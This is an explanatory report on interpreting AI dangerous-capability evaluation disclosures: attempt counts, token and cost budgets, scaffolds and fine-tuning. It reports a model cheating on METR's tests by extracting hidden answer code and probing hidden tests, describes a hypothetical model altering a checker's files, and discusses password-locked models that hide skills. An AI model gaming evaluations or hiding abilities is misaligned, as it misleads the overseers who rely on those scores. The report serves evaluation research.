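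Newer methods try to measure rare outputs directly with fewer attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a substitute model, then reweights them to estimate how often the original would produce a harmful one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model but periodically shifts effort towards the partial answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. A thousand attempts with either method can reveal much more than a thousand ordinary ones, so a developer that reports a count has to name the method too. It also has to say whether it was estimating a rate or looking for an example, because finding one failure doesn't show how probable such failures are (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

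### Who picks out the successful attempt

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as choosing the best of k answers using an oracle that already knows the tests. Best-of-N uses a stated rule to choose instead.

A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one was right for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers picked the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability, they were right for 44.5% of problems, about a sixth of the way from 37.7% to 77.5%.

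Brown and colleagues found an even wider gap on a mathematics test. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best of their selection methods, which used majority votes and a second model that scored the answers, improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because more attempts make the model's most common answer more certain to win, even on problems where it is wrong. They estimate that the vote settles within a few dozen attempts.

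The most relevant figure depends on whether a real user could recognise success. Someone trying to break into a computer can run each attempt and see whether it works, so pass@k is close to what they would get, as long as failed attempts don't set off an alarm. Someone following advice on growing a pathogen might need weeks and scarce materials to test each answer. If they lack the training to spot bad answers by reading them, their prospects are closer to pass@1, or to best-of-N with a selection rule they could apply themselves. A trained biologist could discard many of the bad answers before testing and would do better.

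A low pass@k is good evidence that a model lacks a skill in the tested setup, because any real user would choose among the answers less well than the oracle that pass@k assumes. A low best-of-N score is weaker evidence, since the selection rule may be at fault. However, a high best-of-N score shows that some usable rule can find the right answers, while a model with a high pass@k may still be of little help to a novice.

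Pass@k shows almost nothing on a multiple-choice test, because blind guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%. Developers who report repeated attempts on such tests should use a vote or another selection rule instead.

Some researchers also forecast best-of-N scores, meaning the highest score among N answers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) predicts this score for large N from a much smaller number of answers, using an assumption about the shape of the upper tail of the score distribution. The scores are rewards that a scoring system gives each answer, so a higher predicted score means more correct answers only if the scoring system can recognise a correct answer.

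### What counts as an attempt

Pass@k is calculated from the number of attempts and the number of successes, and testers have to decide what counts as each. In the melody example, the model succeeded in two of 20 attempts. Suppose that in eight of the other attempts it found the checking program's files and altered them so that its answer would pass. If the developer counts these eight as failures, pass@5 is still 45%. If it drops them, there are two successes in 12 attempts and pass@5 is 68%. If it counts them as successes, pass@5 is 98%. A report that gives only the final percentage, or even the percentage and the number 20, doesn't show how the developer counted these eight attempts.

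In a real case from June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length judged by how long the task takes skilled people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

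METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

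| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

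None of the three rules is right for every purpose. An answer stolen from the test files doesn't show that a model can write software, but it is some evidence that the model can break into computer systems, and scoring it as a failure in a test of that ability would understate the risk. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different scaffold might have produced different figures.

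METR's three numbers are a good example of what summary disclosure can achieve. Readers can see from them that the headline result depends mainly on a scoring decision, without learning how to repeat the exploits. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours, readers could have mistaken it for an ordinary result with a fairly wide margin of error.

Attempts that end in a refusal, a crash or an exhausted budget need a rule, just as cheating does, because a tester may quietly rerun them. Developers also differ in what a single attempt includes. When Brown and colleagues tested models on software faults, one attempt was an entire exchange between the model and its tools. A chorale-writing model that can check and repair five drafts within one attempt has had more chances than a model that gets five attempts with one draft each. The number of drafts that fit in an attempt depends on the token limit.

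Scoring errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a checking program wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, a model that never answers correctly will still reach a pass@100 of 63%. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in their set of software faults had unreliable tests that could pass an answer on one run and fail it on another. Their results were similar without those tasks, but developers should check that the same is true of theirs before they report a high score from hundreds of attempts.

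### When a flat curve misleads

Checking programs can also reject correct answers, in which case extra attempts may not help. When Brown and colleagues ran the published solutions to 122 competitive programming problems through the test's own checks, solutions listed as correct failed for 35 of the problems. Some of these problems allowed several right answers, but the checks accepted only one. On a school mathematics test, a Llama 3 model solved all but one problem at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the answer key was wrong for the remaining problem.

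The curve for that problem would look exactly like the curve for a problem beyond the model's ability. As Singh and Singh stress, changing a limit, the scoring or the answer-extraction rule changes what pass@k measures. The diligent developer's plateau at 35 reflects the model's performance without instructions on which notation to use.

Real plateaus are often ambiguous. All eight models in the Pythia family scored zero on the competitive programming problems after 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. This is plausible, since other models scored above zero on the same problems, so the checks accepted at least some answers. But it is still a guess, because the scores would also be zero if the Pythia models had needed a different format for their programs.

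Developers can easily rule out some of these faults by running known correct answers through the checking program and publishing the share that pass, which reveals nothing sensitive. This would have caught the wrong answer in the key, but probably not the chorale developer's mistake, because anyone entering Bach's own harmonisations would naturally use the notation that the program reads.

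## Reading token, time and compute budgets

The diligent chorale developer made ten attempts at each of 100 melodies, with up to 50,000 tokens per attempt, so the whole test could have used up to 50 million tokens. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed models 50 million tokens for a single attempt at a single task. A model report could describe either test as having "a budget of 50 million tokens", although the models AISI tested could use a thousand times as many tokens on each attempt.

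### What "budget" can mean

A limit per attempt determines how long the model can work before it has to stop. The total budget for a test is that limit multiplied by the number of attempts per task and the number of tasks, and it mostly shows the resources the testing used. Readers who want to know what a model can do need the limit per attempt and the number of attempts per task.

Even tokens are counted differently from paper to paper. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and its provider can cache that text so that rereading it takes less compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached text in full towards a budget of 100 million tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts each cached token as a tenth of a new input token, and each token the model writes as two new input tokens. If an agent reads a million new tokens, rereads eight million cached ones and writes a million,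 it has used 10 million tokens by the first method and 3.8 million by the second.

How much a model can do within a time limit depends on how fast the hardware and tools run. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, allows between ten minutes and 3.3 hours per task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated from their own runs that these limits amount to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. How much computation a money limit buys depends on prices, which change. Some testers instead cap the number of turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. If a test has several limits, testers should report which one stopped the failed attempts, because the others may have made no difference.

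Staff hours are a separate budget that can't be converted into tokens. Testers spend them mainly on prompts and scaffolds, before the scored attempts begin. The diligent developer would have gained more from another hour of reading failed answers than from another million tokens.

### Many short attempts or a few long ones

In this invented example, a developer has 500,000 tokens to harmonize each melody, enough for ten attempts of 50,000 or one of 500,000. A short hymn tune takes 30,000 tokens, but the model gets the harmony right one time in ten and can't detect its mistakes, so the single long attempt still has a 10% chance of success. Ten short attempts have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of producing at least one success. A much longer melody takes 300,000 tokens of drafting, checking and repair, so all ten short attempts run out of tokens and fail, while the long attempt succeeds half the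 time.

Many short attempts reward varied guesses, while a long attempt tests whether a model can keep track of its work, notice mistakes and recover from them. Attacking a computer network takes sustained work of this kind, so a developer who tested only short attempts could miss a model's ability to do it.

McFadyen and colleagues, a team at AISI, measured the difference for six models by comparing one attempt that had the whole budget with ten attempts that split the same total budget. The table gives their averages at the largest total budget they tried. The last column gives the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

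| Test | Tokens per task | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
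| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

On the last three tests, where the model works with tools over many steps, splitting the budget across ten attempts helped only near the top of the range. With smaller totals, each attempt got too little of the budget. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one, though that test had only 12 tasks. The column for ten attempts gives pass@10, which counts only the best attempt, so it can overstate practical performance on tests such as HealthBench, where a real user might not recognise the best answer.

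### Where a curve ends

A score-against-budget curve shows how many tasks a model has solved after using a given number of tokens, dollars or hours. Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of long attempts if they record when each success came. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, capped the cost of each run without telling the agents, then read off the success rate at lower caps. Hiding the cap matters because a model told it has 50 million tokens may spend more of them on planning, so its progress after two million would understate what it could do with a limit of two million.

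If the curve was still rising when the test stopped, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues check this with the gain over the last doubling of the budget, scaled to a tenfold increase:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

A model that scores 46% with 25 million tokens and 48% with 50 million is gaining 2/log₁₀(2), or 6.6, percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A rate below one point is treated as a sign that the curve has nearly levelled off. Small tests can't support such a fine distinction, because with 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a single extra success during the last doubling comes to 3.3 points per tenfold increase.

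It also helps to know how many attempts reached the limit. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback on their answers, 34.5% of attempts on Terminal-Bench used the whole budget. On HealthBench none did, because the models began repeating themselves and the testers' software ended the attempts. A higher limit could help the unfinished Terminal-Bench attempts but would not affect the HealthBench ones unless something else changed.

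Letting models submit further answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 9.3 points without feedback, and 25.2 points when the testers told them whether they were right. The larger gain is relevant only to users who can check each attempt, as many hackers can.

### AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, compares models released before and during November 2025 on private hacking exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the model's earlier work so it could continue after filling its working memory. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples showed that bigger budgets helped but were too small to give precise success rates.

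Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 50 to 51 million tokens would add only 0.15 points, so the curve would look flat on a linear axis, but doubling the budget to 100 million would still add 5.4 points. Readers should therefore look for a plateau on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling covers the same distance.

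The average attempt under AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. A small group with $15,000, the attacker's budget in an example from the STREAM standard, could pay for about 1,500 such attempts or a smaller number of much longer ones. Even this generous test therefore involved much less spending on one target than a small group could afford.

AISI's network-attack range shows how much a test with a low limit can understate a model's ability. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to finish, and it completed 22 steps on average,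 compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

*More compute, more capability*, a later AISI post, says that no model AISI tested finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish it. Several of the weaker models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so their curves are least certain at high budgets, where the results matter most.

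In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had finished it three times, but a rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If two equally good versions finished nine attempts between them, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 37% of the time. The second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence, because the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had never finished it.

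These results apply to weakly defended networks. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

It is unclear whether the newer version would do even better with more tokens. By McFadyen and colleagues' rule, its curve on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens, short of a full score. In its May post, AISI expected larger budgets to bring further gains, especially for recent models. Both could be right, since an average over ten runs may stop rising for a while once six runs have finished and the other four are stuck.

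AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for its long-term trend, which makes new models comparable with old ones but understates what the new ones can do. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the limit had caused its earlier failures on that task.

A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that tasks that take people ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. It also estimated that the best models complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours equally often with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since May, when the longest in the suite took 12 hours.

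### A fixed budget for unsolved mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives enough detail for readers to draw part of a curve themselves. The test, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

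Astra's two solutions took 15 and 16 hours, and its failed attempts reached the spending limit, so money was the limit that mattered. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated spending with those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts meant to stop at $300 actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405.

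The mistake shows what a larger budget would have achieved. The table below follows from the published costs, assuming every unsuccessful attempt cost at least $545.

| Limit per problem | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | $13,600 | none solved |
| $250 | 2 | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| $300 | 2 | $20,300 | $10,100 |
| $410 | 3 | $27,500 | $9,200 |
| $545 | 3 | $36,300 | $12,100 |

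Over the last doubling in spending, from about $272 to $545, Astra went from two solutions to three, a gain of 4.9 points per tenfold increase. By the rule of McFadyen and colleagues, the curve was still rising, though with one fewer solution it would have counted as a plateau. The results for $250 and $300 alone might suggest that the curve had levelled off.

The last column shows what Irregular calls cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra money is spent on hopeless attempts. With only three solutions, it is too erratic to show where the low point is.

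Even this small curve is flawed, because the tool that let Astra check its remaining budget used the wrong prices. It showed about $140 left when Astra had already spent the intended $300. If Astra had seen the correct balance, it might have paced its work differently.

Epoch AI also ran more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. That is about $44,000 per solved problem, but some of the money was spent solving the same problems again. For example, Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, each costing between $47 and $271.

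Not all of the extra solutions needed a higher limit. Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts for $363, less than it had spent on a failed attempt in the benchmark run. Either luck or the changed setup made the difference. Of the 63 problems it never solved, 56 had two to five completed attempts. Even five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 45%, by the method in the previous section.

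Epoch AI still gives Astra's score as 2 of 68 because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. This is the right choice for comparing models, but the five solutions are more informative about what a well-funded user could get from Astra, even though nobody can say exactly which change produced them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. At least 12 of the problems that Astra failed to solve were therefore solvable with existing methods. These solutions weren't produced under a common budget, so they can't be used to extend Astra's curve.

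### Spending is not skill

A budget measures how much testers used, and critics of summary figures can fairly object that it doesn't show how well they used it. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit on HealthBench from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, more than 600 times as much, added only 0.3 points to the average score. Yet dividing those 10 million tokens among ten attempts raised the success rate considerably, as the earlier table shows, and a reader could not learn this from the total alone.

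The method of using a token budget also affects the score, and which method is better can depend on the size of the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared ways of using the same number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks with the model Claude Sonnet 4. With 5,000 tokens, drawing separate answers and keeping the best solved 77.8% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model got feedback and revised its work solved 93.3%. With 1,000 tokens, separate answers solved 80.0% and the feedback loop solved 57.8%. A tester who chose the method on the smaller budget and kept it for the larger one would have used the weaker method. With only 15 tasks, the gap at 5,000 tokens amounts to two or three tasks.

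Comparisons between models are harder still. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task and GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A budget that is ample for one model may therefore be too small for another, though it doesn't follow that GLM-5.3 would have done better with fewer tokens.

Reported gains also depend on the starting point. AISI describes a gain of about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rose from one million tokens to 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues report smaller gains because they started from the largest budgets in common use. They found a gain of 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench, starting from about 7.3 million tokens, and 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, starting from about 16 million. A developer could therefore make more effort look pointless, without stating anything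 false, by choosing the higher starting point.

The diligent developer's token limit would look ample despite the faulty prompt, since only 4% of the attempts reached it.

### When a budget is too small

The objection is much weaker when the budget is small. If a developer gave a model two million tokens on The Last Ones and reported that it couldn't finish, a reader could dismiss the claim without seeing the prompt or the scaffold, because no model that AISI tested had finished with fewer than 30 million. A future model might need fewer, but the developer would have to show that.

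For tests without such a record, a reader can look at the share of attempts that ran out of tokens and at how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. These budgets would differ between models, so developers would have to repeat the check for each release.

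All this requires developers to publish the limit, and many don't. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on their five non-cyber tests, including model reports, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no cost limit. AISI published its token limits and the average cost of an attempt even for its private hacking exercises.

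## Reading scaffold categories and fine-tuning scale

Developers can report attempt counts and token limits as numbers, but they may describe a scaffold only with a label, such as "standard agent" or "custom harness" ("harness" is another word for scaffold). For fine-tuning, they may publish a label and the number of examples. Setups with the same label can produce very different scores, so the objection that summaries hide the choices that matter is strongest for scaffolds and fine-tuning.

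### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come with no instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It tests nothing dangerous, but like attacking a computer network, it takes sustained work over many steps. The nonprofit behind it, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

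The two harnesses differ in what the model can retain between requests. Astra reasons privately before it acts. With the Standard harness, it can carry forward notes it saves, but not the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning and also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
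|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. With effort matched, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. ARC Prize scores a single run, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little. But the lowest Provider Adapter score is 34 points above the highest Standard score, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

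Judging these runs by cost would have misled a reader. Every Standard run cost more than every Provider Adapter run, yet the most expensive one scored only 35.2%. The $10,000 cap per run in ARC Prize's testing policy would not have helped either, because all twelve published costs exceed it.

OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores puzzled its staff. They examined some of the attempts and saw that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but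 ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a larger gap.

The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. For a dangerous-capability test, the higher score is more relevant, because any developer who pays for access to the model can turn on the same settings. Testing only with the Standard harness would have understated what an ordinary customer could get from Astra.

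News coverage can also separate scores from their labels. OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening lines of its launch announcement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits making the same mistake. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

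### Describing a scaffold so that the difference shows

Many reasonable descriptions of the two harnesses would have missed the difference between them. Neither harness gave Astra a code interpreter or web search, and ARC Prize documents both harnesses in a public code repository. The tools and scaffold field on the one-page form records the kinds of tools and whether the scaffold is public or custom, so an honest entry for either harness would have been "no tools, public scaffold".

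The missing category is memory. ARC Prize's policy now describes each harness in a sentence or two, and those sentences do show the difference. Developers could do the same for dangerous-capability tests by answering a few fixed questions:

| Question | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between steps? | Notes the model chooses to keep | The model's private reasoning |
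| What happens when the history gets too long? | The oldest messages drop out (as of July 2026) | Compaction |
| Does it use the provider's own memory features? | No | Yes |
| Does the model have outside tools? | No | No |

These answers would give an attacker almost nothing, since OpenAI publicly recommends both settings to its customers.

The name "Standard" would not have been enough. It suggests the way people normally use the model, but OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex keep the model's reasoning and use compaction.

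The category "custom" is just as vague. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.2% to clearing every level. But in tests with Duke University reported by The Decoder, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The builders had put their own understanding of the familiar game into the harness, and it did not transfer to the other game.

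A report should therefore state whether the testers built the scaffold for the scored tasks and whether it also worked on tasks they hadn't seen. Building a scaffold for a particular task is legitimate in a test of hacking, because an attacker who cares about one target can do the same. The score is misleading only if the developer presents it as a measure of general skill.

### Why the same technique can help a lot or not at all

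ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the scaffold and the run. A difference of a few points can still be large relative to a low score. In OpenAI's launch post, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, changed from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell.

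In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts, such as the spacing and separators, without changing their meaning. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 points between formats, though a gap that large was not typical and the model is now very old. A summary would describe all those prompts the same way, for example as "a prompt with worked examples".

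McCaslin and colleagues cite another early result, from Davidson and colleagues (2023), on "post-training enhancements". Training a model to use tools, putting it in an agent scaffold or asking it to reason step by step could each raise its scores enough to rival those of a much larger model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which other techniques barely helped gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. In one scaffold for hacking exercises, the model proposed several next actions at each step and picked the best, which added no more than four percentage points. On a multiple-choice biology test, having many copies of the model vote on the answer added nothing.

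A likely explanation is that a technique helps only if it addresses whatever was holding the model back. Astra kept losing its earlier reasoning, so better memory helped a lot. In the hacking exercises, gpt-oss wasted time on slow commands, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Choosing among several possible next actions does little to fix those problems. A list of techniques is therefore much more informative alongside a count of why attempts failed, because readers can then check whether the testers' changes addressed the failures they saw.

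### What fine-tuning figures mean

Testers mainly fine-tune models with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Readers need to know which method the testers used to make sense of a reported number of examples. "300 examples" means 300 demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning but 300 tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model may attempt each task many times.

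Even when a report also gives the fine-tuning method, the number of examples mostly shows how much material the testers gathered. One example could be a multiple-choice question or the full record of a hacking exercise with hundreds of steps. A token count would help account for differences in length, but not in quality.

Training compute shows how long the testers kept training the model and roughly what an attacker would have to pay to do the same. It is more useful when reported with a curve of the score during training. If the score was still rising at the end, more training might have helped. If it rose and then fell, the model may have begun to memorise the training tasks, and the testers should have kept an earlier version.

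Readers can judge from the type of data whether the training addressed the skill in the test. Suppose the diligent chorale developer fine-tuned the model on 3,000 chorales in a notation that the checking program can't read. The training would reinforce the mistake, and the score might fall below 35. Thirty chorales in the right notation could raise it well past the threshold of 40, though by size alone the larger dataset would look like a hundred times the effort.

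Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has criticised reports that give even less detail than a count. McCaslin and colleagues cite his objection that "custom fine-tuning" is far less informative than naming the type of data and the training method. The phrase could mean an afternoon of training on loosely related questions or a month of training on expert demonstrations. STREAM therefore asks for a description of the dataset.

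Adler's wider concern was that companies were skipping this kind of test altogether. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), he called for companies to test versions trained to show how far a dangerous ability could go. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and that its public reports didn't make clear whether it was following through. When OpenAI later revised its safety testing, he told CyberScoop that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, but that the company should be clearer that it had backed off its commitment.

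One objection in the comments on Adler's post was that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist at release, because users keep improving their scaffolds. This is true and is a reason to leave a margin for later progress, but a company should still test any specialised version it already has.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Testers usually don't know what a model is capable of, so they can't tell how much of its ability their fine-tuning has recovered. Researchers have avoided this problem by hiding a known ability and then trying to recover it.

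In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to use a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered it completely, and training on one hidden skill could unlock others, including skills behind different passwords. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often worked. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations aren't available.

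For these models, the quality of the data mattered more than the amount. A small dataset is therefore weak evidence of little effort, since thirty good demonstrations may achieve all that fine-tuning can. An exact count is also less useful to readers, so developers lose little by giving the rough size that the one-page form allows, provided they describe the type of data carefully.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden skills harder to recover by adapting circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it would otherwise produce a particular kind of answer. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the more resistant models. A developer who reports extensive prompting may therefore have done enough on a multiple-choice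 test, but the same amount of prompting may have missed the ability on a task that requires long answers.

These experiments probably make fine-tuning look easier than it is in dangerous-capability tests. The researchers knew the skill was there and had hidden it by training, so a little more training could plausibly bring it back. They could also obtain good demonstrations. A developer testing for a skill that few people have, such as troubleshooting work with a rare pathogen, may find that nobody can write enough of them. If a model's hidden skill exceeds that of every available expert, nobody can provide demonstrations at the right level.

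### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI published a much fuller account of fine-tuning in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain it and the developer can't withdraw it. So before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

OpenAI assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialised data and had a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This assumption gives readers a standard for judging the rest of the work. The seven-figure sum is the assumed attacker's budget, not a figure for what OpenAI spent on its own training.

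| Detail | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning with a web browser | Reinforcement learning with a command line and a web browser |
| Data | Public and internal biology and chemistry questions, lab protocols with deliberate errors, browsing tasks, and training against refusals | 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text |
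| Other methods tried | Votes among many copies of the model | Supervised fine-tuning, choosing among several next actions, repeated attempts |
| Main result | Large gains on some tests, but below human experts at finding errors in protocols | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |

For hacking, the researchers trained on high-school, college and uncategorised challenges and kept the professional ones for the final score. They used a separate public set of challenges to decide when to stop training. They also blocked websites with published solutions so that the model couldn't use the browser to look up answers.

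A reader can learn a lot from this without the data. According to the paper, the training set covered cryptography well but included no real-world zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. The paper's list of untried improvements includes scaffolds that help an agent keep track of its work and delegate tasks. Given how much memory helped Astra, the omission of those scaffolds looks more serious now than it did in 2025, though Astra is a different model and played games rather than attacking networks.

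The explanation of the results is as useful as the list of methods. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither could help much in hacking, because gpt-oss never refused and the browser found something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and had trouble with its tools. A larger set of similar challenges might not have fixed either problem, so the number of challenges, 264, is of little use by itself for judging how close the researchers came to the worst case.

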